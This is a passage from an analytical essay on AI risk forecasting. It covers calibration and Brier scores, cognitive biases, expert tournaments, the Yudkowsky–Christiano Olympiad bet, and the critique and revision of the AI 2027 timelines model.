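A commenter on Clarke's post described the opposite mistake, "anti-deference". For example, if the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that deep learning can't lead to AGI, and nobody in AI safety takes him seriously, people there may respond by expecting AGI even sooner. The commenter thought that the community also ignores whole fields relevant to timelines, including mainstream cognitive science, electrical engineering and the history of technology.

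Someone who thinks Marcus is a poor guide has a reason to ignore his opinion, but not to move away from it. If he would deny that AGI is near whether or not it was, a person who gave the claim 60% before hearing him should still give it 60% afterwards. Going up to 70% would require believing that he is about one and a half times as likely to deny the claim when it is true as when it is false. Very few people are wrong that reliably. A better reason to become more confident is having studied the critics' best arguments and found them weaker than expected.

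Outsiders can also be more useful than their accuracy suggests, because they are less likely to repeat the insiders' mistakes. Ten insiders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.82 independent opinions, and an eleventh would raise this to 1.83. An outsider whose errors are independent of theirs, but typically three times as large, would raise it to 1.93 if people gave that opinion the small weight it deserves. The outsider therefore adds about seven times as much as another insider would. This assumes that the outsider isn't biased in a particular direction, and some prominent critics probably are, since they, like safety researchers, have reputations to protect.

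## Does confidence show that a view is accurate?

Listeners who can't check an argument about AI risk often judge it by how sure the speaker sounds. One person says catastrophe is nearly certain, another says it's a fantasy, and both may sound more authoritative than a researcher who admits to being confused. Their confidence is useful evidence only if people who feel that sure are usually right.

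### Scoring two forecasters

Events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The most common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

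Suppose two people forecast the same ten events. The confident one gives every event 95% and the cautious one gives every event 70%.

| Events that happen | Confident (95%) | Cautious (70%) | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

If seven events happen, the confident forecaster does worse than someone who knows nothing and says 50% every time. Her seven successes add almost nothing to her total, but each of the three failures adds 0.9025. If nine events happen, she beats the cautious forecaster, who was less sure than he should have been. Nobody could have told from how the two forecasters sounded whether seven or nine events would happen.

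Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. That forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21, while someone who says 90% on the days when it rains and 10% on the days when it doesn't scores 0.01.

Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, so forecasters have to be compared with one another. Lu's *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) made this comparison using 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Judged by Brier scores, the best AI models of the time seemed to beat the human crowd but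 did clearly worse than a group of experts.

A forecaster can also score well without understanding anything. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, supplies the current market price with some of its questions, and an entrant could simply copy it. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that copying the price would have outscored 442 entrants by August 2026, and that no entrant had beaten the price once he corrected for the number he was testing.

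### One event, one chance

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100 and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance. Neither forecast can be scored before 2100, or ever if the catastrophe happens. If humanity survives, Ann's Brier score will be 0.0001 and Ben's will be 0.01, both of which are excellent. Survival would be 99% likely on Ann's view and 90% likely on Ben's, so observing it would shift the odds toward Ann's view by a factor of only 1.1. We would still hardly know which of them had been right, although a tenfold difference in the risk matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do now.

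Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concede in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments fit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and good proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find. There is still indirect evidence from psychological studies of how confidence relates to knowledge on questions with known answers, and from some nearer-term AI forecasts that have come due.

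### Explaining a flush toilet

In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked 16 Yale graduate students to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters, on a scale from 1 to 7. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them and rated themselves again, and their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In later studies, ratings fell less when people had to name capital cities, and didn't fall when they described how to cook something or retold the plot of a film. So people seem especially prone to overrate their understanding of mechanisms, which are what a gears-level model describes.

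Philip Fernbach and colleagues extended the experiment to politics in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013). They asked 198 Americans about policies such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After trying to explain how a policy would work, participants rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. In a second experiment, people who listed their reasons for supporting or opposing a policy didn't become more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues suggested that reasons can come from values or hearsay, while explaining a mechanism forces people to notice what they don't know.

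Only part of this result replicated. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications with about a thousand participants in total. People again said they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions didn't become more moderate. Someone who writes out how AI could cause a catastrophe, as Nanda recommends, should therefore expect to find gaps, but the exercise may not correct an extreme conclusion. If they still hold that conclusion afterwards, that is only weak evidence that it's right.

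### When a longer story sounds likelier

In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. But the typical estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

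This is the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman described in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known example, 85% of 142 students thought that Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The wording of a question greatly affects how many people make the error. In a question about the health of men in a survey, 65% of people made it when asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many men out of a hundred.

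A detailed account of how AI escapes from a laboratory, copies itself and seizes a power grid may likewise sound more probable than "AI causes a catastrophe", which includes it. The same goes for a detailed account of how governments and companies keep AI under control. But the forecasters in 1982 may have underrated the shorter story rather than overrated the longer one. Those who heard only about a suspension may not have thought of an invasion as a way for it to happen, and so may have given too low a number. Detail can legitimately raise someone's estimate by revealing a route they had overlooked, as long as they also raise their estimate of the general outcome.

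Splitting a story into steps and multiplying their probabilities can make the overall estimate too low, as critics of Carlsmith's six probabilities feared. Someone with a detailed model could estimate the probability of the whole story, then estimate it again step by step, and ask why the two answers differ.

### The adviser who sounds sure

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Paul Price and Eric Stone had people compare two imaginary financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to go up. One gave moderate probabilities that fitted the results well, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme ones. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think he knew more. Price and Stone called this the confidence heuristic.

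Confidence is a reasonable sign of accuracy if people usually sound surer when they know more. It is less useful when someone sounds sure regardless of what they know, and listeners then need to see that person's mistakes to judge their credibility. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) found that mock jurors at first believed a confident witness more than a hesitant one, but found the confident witness less credible once both had been shown to be wrong about the same detail. People who make confident claims about the ultimate fate of humanity are unlikely to be proved wrong in this way, but listeners can still check what they said about events that have already happened.

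### Experts with one big idea

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts gave about 82,000 probabilities, typically for whether something such as a country's growth would rise, fall or stay the same. On average, they did little better than someone who gave each outcome the same chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends.

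How the experts thought mattered more to their accuracy than their credentials or political views. Tetlock used a questionnaire about how they reasoned to sort them into hedgehogs and foxes, terms he took from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explained most things with one large idea, while foxes drew on many smaller ones and often qualified their own claims. The hedgehogs were more confident and less accurate, and did especially badly on long-range forecasts within their own specialty, where they knew enough to explain away anything that didn't fit.

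Tetlock acknowledged that the hedgehogs occasionally foresaw a dramatic change that the foxes missed, though they also raised many false alarms. He didn't assign anyone to think like a fox, so the study can't show that a hedgehog who changed habits would forecast better. Someone can have a gears-level model without being a hedgehog. The risk comes from using one model for every question and treating each surprise as a detail that the model can accommodate. Someone whose whole view of AI follows from a single claim about intelligence has reason to worry about that, whether the view is that AI will kill everyone or that AI is only a tool.

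### Four months of argument

From June to October 2022, Tetlock and his colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 generalist superforecasters debated with 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Participants forecast alone, then in teams, and wrote explanations for one another. The organisers paid them for accuracy and for persuading others.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
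|---|---|---|
| At least a tenth of humanity dies in a catastrophe | 9% | 20% |
| Humanity goes extinct, from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

These are medians, and the first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. "Extinction" included any fall in the population to below 5,000, which Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes is still very hard to bring about. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%.

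The two groups disagreed most about AI, and months of debate hardly changed that. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how much risk other people would predict.

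Participants gave more mundane explanations. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often getting comments on it more than a week later, after forgetting the reasoning. Another said that none of their conversations in written comment threads had ever changed anyone's mind. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster, wanted to concentrate on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI might surpass people, but the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. So the tournament shows only that this format didn't bring the groups together, and a better one might.

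The experts were not a neutral sample either. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters who answered gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, and the AI experts gave 6%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what happens once AGI exists, as it had been when superforecasters assessed Carlsmith's premises.

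Some of these small numbers may be less reliable than they look. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw different examples. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

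*Tetlock on low AI xrisk* argued that everyone should worry less about AI, because superforecasters had beaten experts in Tetlock's earlier work. A reader replied that other forecasters with excellent records, including the group Samotsvety, gave much higher estimates of the risk. Both arguments assume that accuracy on short-term questions carries over to questions about extinction.

### The first results

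By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students.

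| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' would imply 1 in 500. But one mistake about the general pace of AI would produce all four surprises, so they count for much less than four separate errors. The forecasters also overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it turned out to be, and expected far more machinery for removing carbon dioxide from the air than was built.

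Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual didn't beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend.

The correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risks was close to zero, for AI as for the other threats. The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust. As it is, the superforecasters' record in this tournament is no reason to accept their 0.38%, nor are the experts' better guesses about benchmarks a reason to accept their 3%. The correlation may be weak partly because people who disagree about extinction often expect much the same thing in the next few years. The participants most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run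 indicators, so those questions could do little to separate them. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

A survey of a very different group had a similar result. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly early in their AI careers and worried about catastrophe, to forecast the coming year. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which Epoch AI produced with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project (publisher of the scenario AI 2027), analysed the results. The median forecasts on AI benchmarks were mostly close. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The forecasters underestimated the best score on a test of hacking skill, predicting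 62% when it was 82%, and expected three AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue when they reached $30.4 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later.

### Forecasts overtaken within months

The institute has since been surveying a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. Late in 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming benchmark in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the benchmark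 had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had together solved three, so the jump was smaller than it looked.

In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The forecast could still prove accurate, but it allowed for only about 18 more minutes of progress over the next seven months.

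Superforecasters may also have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a February 2026 report in which their median prediction was that AI would beat their benchmark score by 2028. The experts' median was 2030. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had already matched the superforecasters. Dominus challenged the announcement, which rests partly on the questions where copying the market price does so well.

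Among 264 experts and superforecasters on the panel who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both 2025 and 2026, the average rating rose, and it rose about twice as much among superforecasters. The superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years sooner than the experts did. In 2022 they had been more sceptical than the experts on nearly every question about AI progress.

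### Gold by 2025

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects AI to transform the world more gradually, disagreed for years about how suddenly AI would advance. In late 2021 they looked for a question on which their predictions differed and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the question as whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's competition would be able to win gold within the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability at 8%. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

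The terms were slightly unclear. Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, which allowed several months more than a deadline set by the competition. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked for the stricter version, which required the AI to be built before the competition. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-level score. A reader at first doubted that OpenAI's result met the terms, but the market then resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed it.

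Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result shifts the odds between their models by

16% / 8% = 2

Now that an AI has won gold, someone who had trusted Christiano's picture of AI four times as much as Yudkowsky's should trust it only twice as much. If no AI had won, the odds would have shifted toward Christiano by a factor of 92/84, or about 1.1. Both men had thought gold unlikely. Yudkowsky's Brier score on this question was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received.

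Even doubling Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's may be too much. Christiano first recommended this to people who had weighted the two equally, but a reader called it far too strong, since neither had spent much time on the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the remark to a footnote. He called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He did expect a win for Yudkowsky to change his own beliefs about AI, and thought it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40% and his probability of a very rapid takeoff from 30% to 50%.

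Christiano had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years, while Yudkowsky hadn't given a number. Christiano's forecast seems to have held up. In 2025 the companies' systems solved all but the last of the six problems. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system solved problem 6, but Christiano's rule for choosing the hardest problem picked problem 3 that year, which the system couldn't solve.

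Settling a disagreement with questions like this takes a long time. If Yudkowsky's 16% is right, in most cases the event won't happen and the evidence will slightly favour Christiano. On average, each such question would still move the odds towards Yudkowsky, but only by about 3.5%, so it would take nearly ninety independent questions to reach 20 to 1 in his favour. Yudkowsky and Christiano found one such question. They also looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano didn't, but found none that would be settled before AI had transformed the world.

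### Cautious forecasts can be wrong too

A low probability is a confident claim that something won't happen, so giving a low number doesn't guard against overconfidence. The superforecasters who gave 2.3% to Olympiad gold were 97.7% sure that it wouldn't happen by the question's deadline. Saying 50% about everything isn't safe either. If five of a hundred events happen, someone who gave each event 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, which is worse than the roughly 0.05 they would have got by saying 5%.

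Some people choose a number in the middle because opinions vary so widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that disagreement between experts on the institute's panel accounts for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Wide disagreement means that many of them must be badly wrong, but it doesn't show that the people in the middle are right. For Olympiad gold, the forecasts were 2.3% from the superforecasters, 8% from Christiano, 8.6% from the tournament's experts, 16% from Yudkowsky and 30% from a commenter on Christiano's post, who called it "just an intuition". The middle forecast was 8.6%, but the most accurate was the commenter's, who may have been lucky.

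Taking the median forecast works when people err in different directions. Across all the resolved questions in the tournament, the participants' median forecasts were much more accurate than the typical participant's. But on AI benchmarks, most participants' forecasts were too low, so the median was too.

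## What happens when others inspect an explicit AI forecast?

Most of the forecasters who underrated AI published only a number and a short explanation. When such a number proves too low, outsiders can rarely tell which assumption was wrong. A few AI forecasters publish their entire calculation, including formulas and sometimes code. Their models are a good test of Valentine's claim that being able to see a model's parts helps people learn from mistakes and disagreements.

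Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report was the best-known early example, and many people in AI safety deferred to her dates. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system comparable to a human brain. She then estimated how fast computing would get cheaper, how much developers would spend on it, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, mainly because she had lowered the requirement. She was now forecasting AI that could automate research, and thought training on short tasks might be enough to produce it.

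Tom Davidson later kept Cotra's method of estimating the requirement and added AI's contribution to AI research. His model originally predicted AGI in 2040. Computing and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. With those two inputs updated, the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, a revision that nobody could have worked out from the 2040 date alone.

### What goes into the AI 2027 model

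In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, and Nikola Jurkovic (2025) wrote an appendix about the first step, *Timelines Forecast*. It estimated when an AI company would first have a "superhuman coder", a system that could do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company could also run 30 copies of it per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power.

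The simpler of their two methods starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks and works out how long a task can be before an AI system's success rate drops below 80%, a length called the system's 80% time horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic projected the growth of this horizon until it was long enough for a superhuman coder.

| Input | Central value | Source |
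|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | METR's measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months | A compromise between trends of 7, 3.5 and 2.5 months |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (Lifland) or 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Judgement |
| Chance that each doubling takes less time than the last | 45% (Lifland) or 40% (Jurkovic) | Judgement, with some support from recent data |
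| Extra time to make the system fast and cheap | 4 months | Rough estimate from price trends |
| Companies' lead over what they have released | 1.2 months, subtracted | Judgement |

The horizons are in working time, so ten years means 20,000 hours. The model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research more and more as it approaches the milestone. Lifland and Jurkovic ran thousands of simulations, drawing most of the inputs from wide ranges. Both got a median of 2027, and the middle 80% of Lifland's results ran from 2025 to 2039. Both then adjusted for factors the model left out, which moved Lifland's median to 2030 and Jurkovic's to 2028.

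### The same gaps with other people's numbers

Lifland trusted the second method more. It starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of engineering tasks from AI research, and adds the time needed to close several gaps between that system and a superhuman coder. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch made their own estimates with the same method. The table gives everyone's median for each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

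| Gap | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 16 | 18 | 12.7 |
| Much larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No ready-made tests or clear instructions | 3 | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6 | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 32.6 | 42.5 | 74.6 |

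With this method, FutureSearch's median was 2032, compared with 2027 for Jurkovic and 2028 for Lifland. Readers who saw only those dates could have missed that FutureSearch expected AI to take less time to manage long tasks than Jurkovic or Lifland did. The forecasters disagreed most about how long AI would need to learn to work without tests that show whether its code is right. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* reports that FutureSearch's forecasters then added about a year for events outside the model, such as government intervention or a setback at a leading company.

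### Doublings that keep getting shorter

In 40–45% of the original simulations, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes about 4.1 and the third about 3.6. Lifland and Jurkovic called this "superexponential" growth. They thought a system able to do month-long tasks might need few new skills for two-month tasks, and they noted that the time horizons METR measured had been doubling faster since 2024.

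In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who blogs as titotal worked out what this assumption implies. If the first doubling takes time T, then n doublings take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10T, so infinitely many doublings finish within ten times the first doubling time. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. When titotal used the formula to calculate the horizon for 2030, he got a negative number with an imaginary part.

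The limit of 10T doesn't depend on the starting horizon. The next table shows how long it takes to reach Lifland's ten-year requirement from three starting horizons, without accounting for AI speeding up research.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds | 22.2 | 100 months | 41 months |
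| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds more than 13 years if the doubling time is constant, but only eight months if it keeps shrinking.

A Reddit user tried the nanosecond starting point in the published code. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, which supports titotal's criticism that the shape of the curve forces an early date. But the median moved to 2035, because more than half of the simulations didn't use shrinking doubling times, and the change affected those strongly. The criticism therefore applies to only one branch of the model.

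Lifland answers that anyone who lowers the starting horizon this much should also lower the probability of shrinking doublings, because the arguments for them are stronger for long tasks. That is a reasonable reply to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't explain why each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before, instead of 5% or 15%. The original model also included no uncertainty about the 10%.

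### What else titotal found

METR had only 11 data points, and titotal showed that they could support very different forecasts. He fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched the data about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months. He then drew six more curves, each defensible with a plausible story about which data points to ignore. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

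He also applied the model to past years. Its formula for how much AI speeds up research implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate in the appendix was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%.

The second method had a different problem. The appendix described a curve, fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would match the best people in 2026. But the simulation used ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves instead of that curve, and Lifland's ran to 2031. At first titotal called this a falsehood. He apologised after finding the ranges in one of the appendix's tables, but still thought most readers would assume the curve fed into the result.

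A graph on the AI 2027 website didn't come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, though the model used 10%. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who had helped write the story, had both publicly compared new AI systems with the graph. When titotal asked about it, Lifland checked it against simulations in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, as in the story, and agreed that the graph didn't represent them.

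### What the authors conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They apologised for the graph, promised to clarify how they had chosen the RE-Bench dates, and agreed that their model might not need RE-Bench at all. They also withdrew one of their arguments for why each doubling would take less time than the last, which was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. As titotal had pointed out, shorter delays make progress look faster than it is.

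They didn't accept his overall verdict. They still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility and their model the best available, and they challenged others to build a better one. Lifland said that even if doubling times didn't shrink, their other assumptions gave a more than 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. They first wrote that the critique wouldn't significantly change their overall median, but Lifland later edited the reply to say that it might.

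Much of the remaining dispute was about how to handle a factor that could matter a lot but that nobody has measured. In titotal's view, a modeller needs strong evidence or a strong argument to add such a factor. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to include their best guess. Leaving a factor out is also a guess, because it assumes the factor has no effect. But every guessed input gives forecasters another way to arrive at the date they already expected, and Lifland granted that the number of such inputs was a reason to distrust the result.

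Other readers took intermediate positions. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of titotal's post but argued that in several places he demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* accepted much of the critique but defended the use of imperfect models. Its author had already looked through the code, found the superexponential term suspicious, and set its probability to about zero, but hadn't noticed how strange the curve was. Published code lets readers change an assumption they doubt and see what remains of the forecast, which they can't do when given only a date.

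### Repairing the model

Lifland had begun revising the model before titotal published, after suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson. In the simpler method, his median moved from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change, which added about 13 months, was to allow for diminishing returns, meaning each further improvement in software takes more research than the last.

A note that Lifland and Jurkovic added to the appendix in December 2025 describes a bug. In one example, AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. The authors had meant the extra speed, the part above 1, to grow exponentially from 0.1 to 7.5. The code applied the growth to the whole number instead. Halfway to the milestone, the two versions give

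intended: 1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 / 0.1) = 1.87

actual: 1.1 × √(8.5 / 1.1) = 3.06

The bug made the median about nine months too early. It also explains part of what titotal saw when he ran the model backwards. Under the intended formula, the speed of research can't fall below 1, however far back one goes, but in the code it could. He saw a symptom of the bug and concluded that the formula was bad, without finding the missing subtraction.

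At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the whole model. The old model's forecast for a superhuman coder was January 2027, with every input at its median and shrinking doublings switched on. The new model's forecast was December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
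| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Research also needs computing power for experiments | 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly about how time horizons grow | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 of the five years came from measurements showing that the 80% horizon had grown more slowly than the old model's median inputs predicted. Most of the rest came from fixing and rethinking the model, including correcting the bug and the missing diminishing returns, two faults that a careful reader could have found on the day the code appeared.

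The new model's 33 parameters make it harder to check in one respect. Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing one of them, which controls whether doublings get shorter, could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he proposed an eight-parameter alternative that doesn't use time horizons. Its median date for AI doing 99% of the work in AI research was 2032. This is only modest support for the larger model, since Kwa based his alternative on it, spent about 15 hours on the project, and took his inputs from educated guesses, other timelines models and people he asked. He also doubted that anyone could test the alternative on data from before 2026, because AI had automated very little AI research before 2025.

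### Trusted before anyone had checked it

AI 2027 reached a large audience long before critics had worked through its appendices. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Readers could see that the story came with five research appendices and simulation code, and that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, though some had seen only parts of it. Very few could have known that the code contained a bug or that the best-known graph came from somewhere else. The story's detail may have made it more credible, as the invasion of Poland did for the scenario in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. By June, titotal had seen people base life decisions on the model, and he objected to this most.

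One reader of the exchange said he had never put much weight on the technical appendix and had updated only because forecasters with good records found these dates plausible. He thought this was real evidence, but very different from extending a measured trend, and that the presentation blurred the two. Lifland agreed that the appendix had no prominent statement of how much it relied on judgement. He had hesitated to add a disclaimer because some readers might then dismiss the model as useless, though he admitted this worry might be motivated reasoning. He and Jurkovic added a disclaimer in December 2025.

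The model changed its authors' own forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), an early version was the main reason Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028. Lifland moved his from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model.

Newspapers often left out these details. In January 2026, several reported that the authors had postponed their doomsday, but they were comparing the new model's median with 2027, which had been the authors' most likely single year. The authors' medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, were already later because they gave substantial probability to dates long after 2027. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when AI 2027 came out, and had moved to the end of 2030 by January 2026. Over the same period, Lifland's moved from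 2031 to the start of 2035.

### New evidence, or a new way of counting?

The forecasts then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. This milestone is somewhat easier to reach than a superhuman coder, so its dates aren't directly comparable with those from 2025. Between the end of December and April, Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

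Part of this shift came from new data. METR had tested several new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and the models' time horizons continued the fast trend that began in 2024. METR had also released a new version of its measurements, which showed a steeper trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. The definition of the milestone stayed the same, and METR's measurements don't show what horizon it requires. Going from one year to three takes log₂3, or about 1.6, doublings. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months. His median moved by roughly a year and a half, so perhaps a third of that shift came from his impression of Opus 4.6.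 That impression may have been sound, but someone who disagrees with it can add the six months back and keep the rest of his update.

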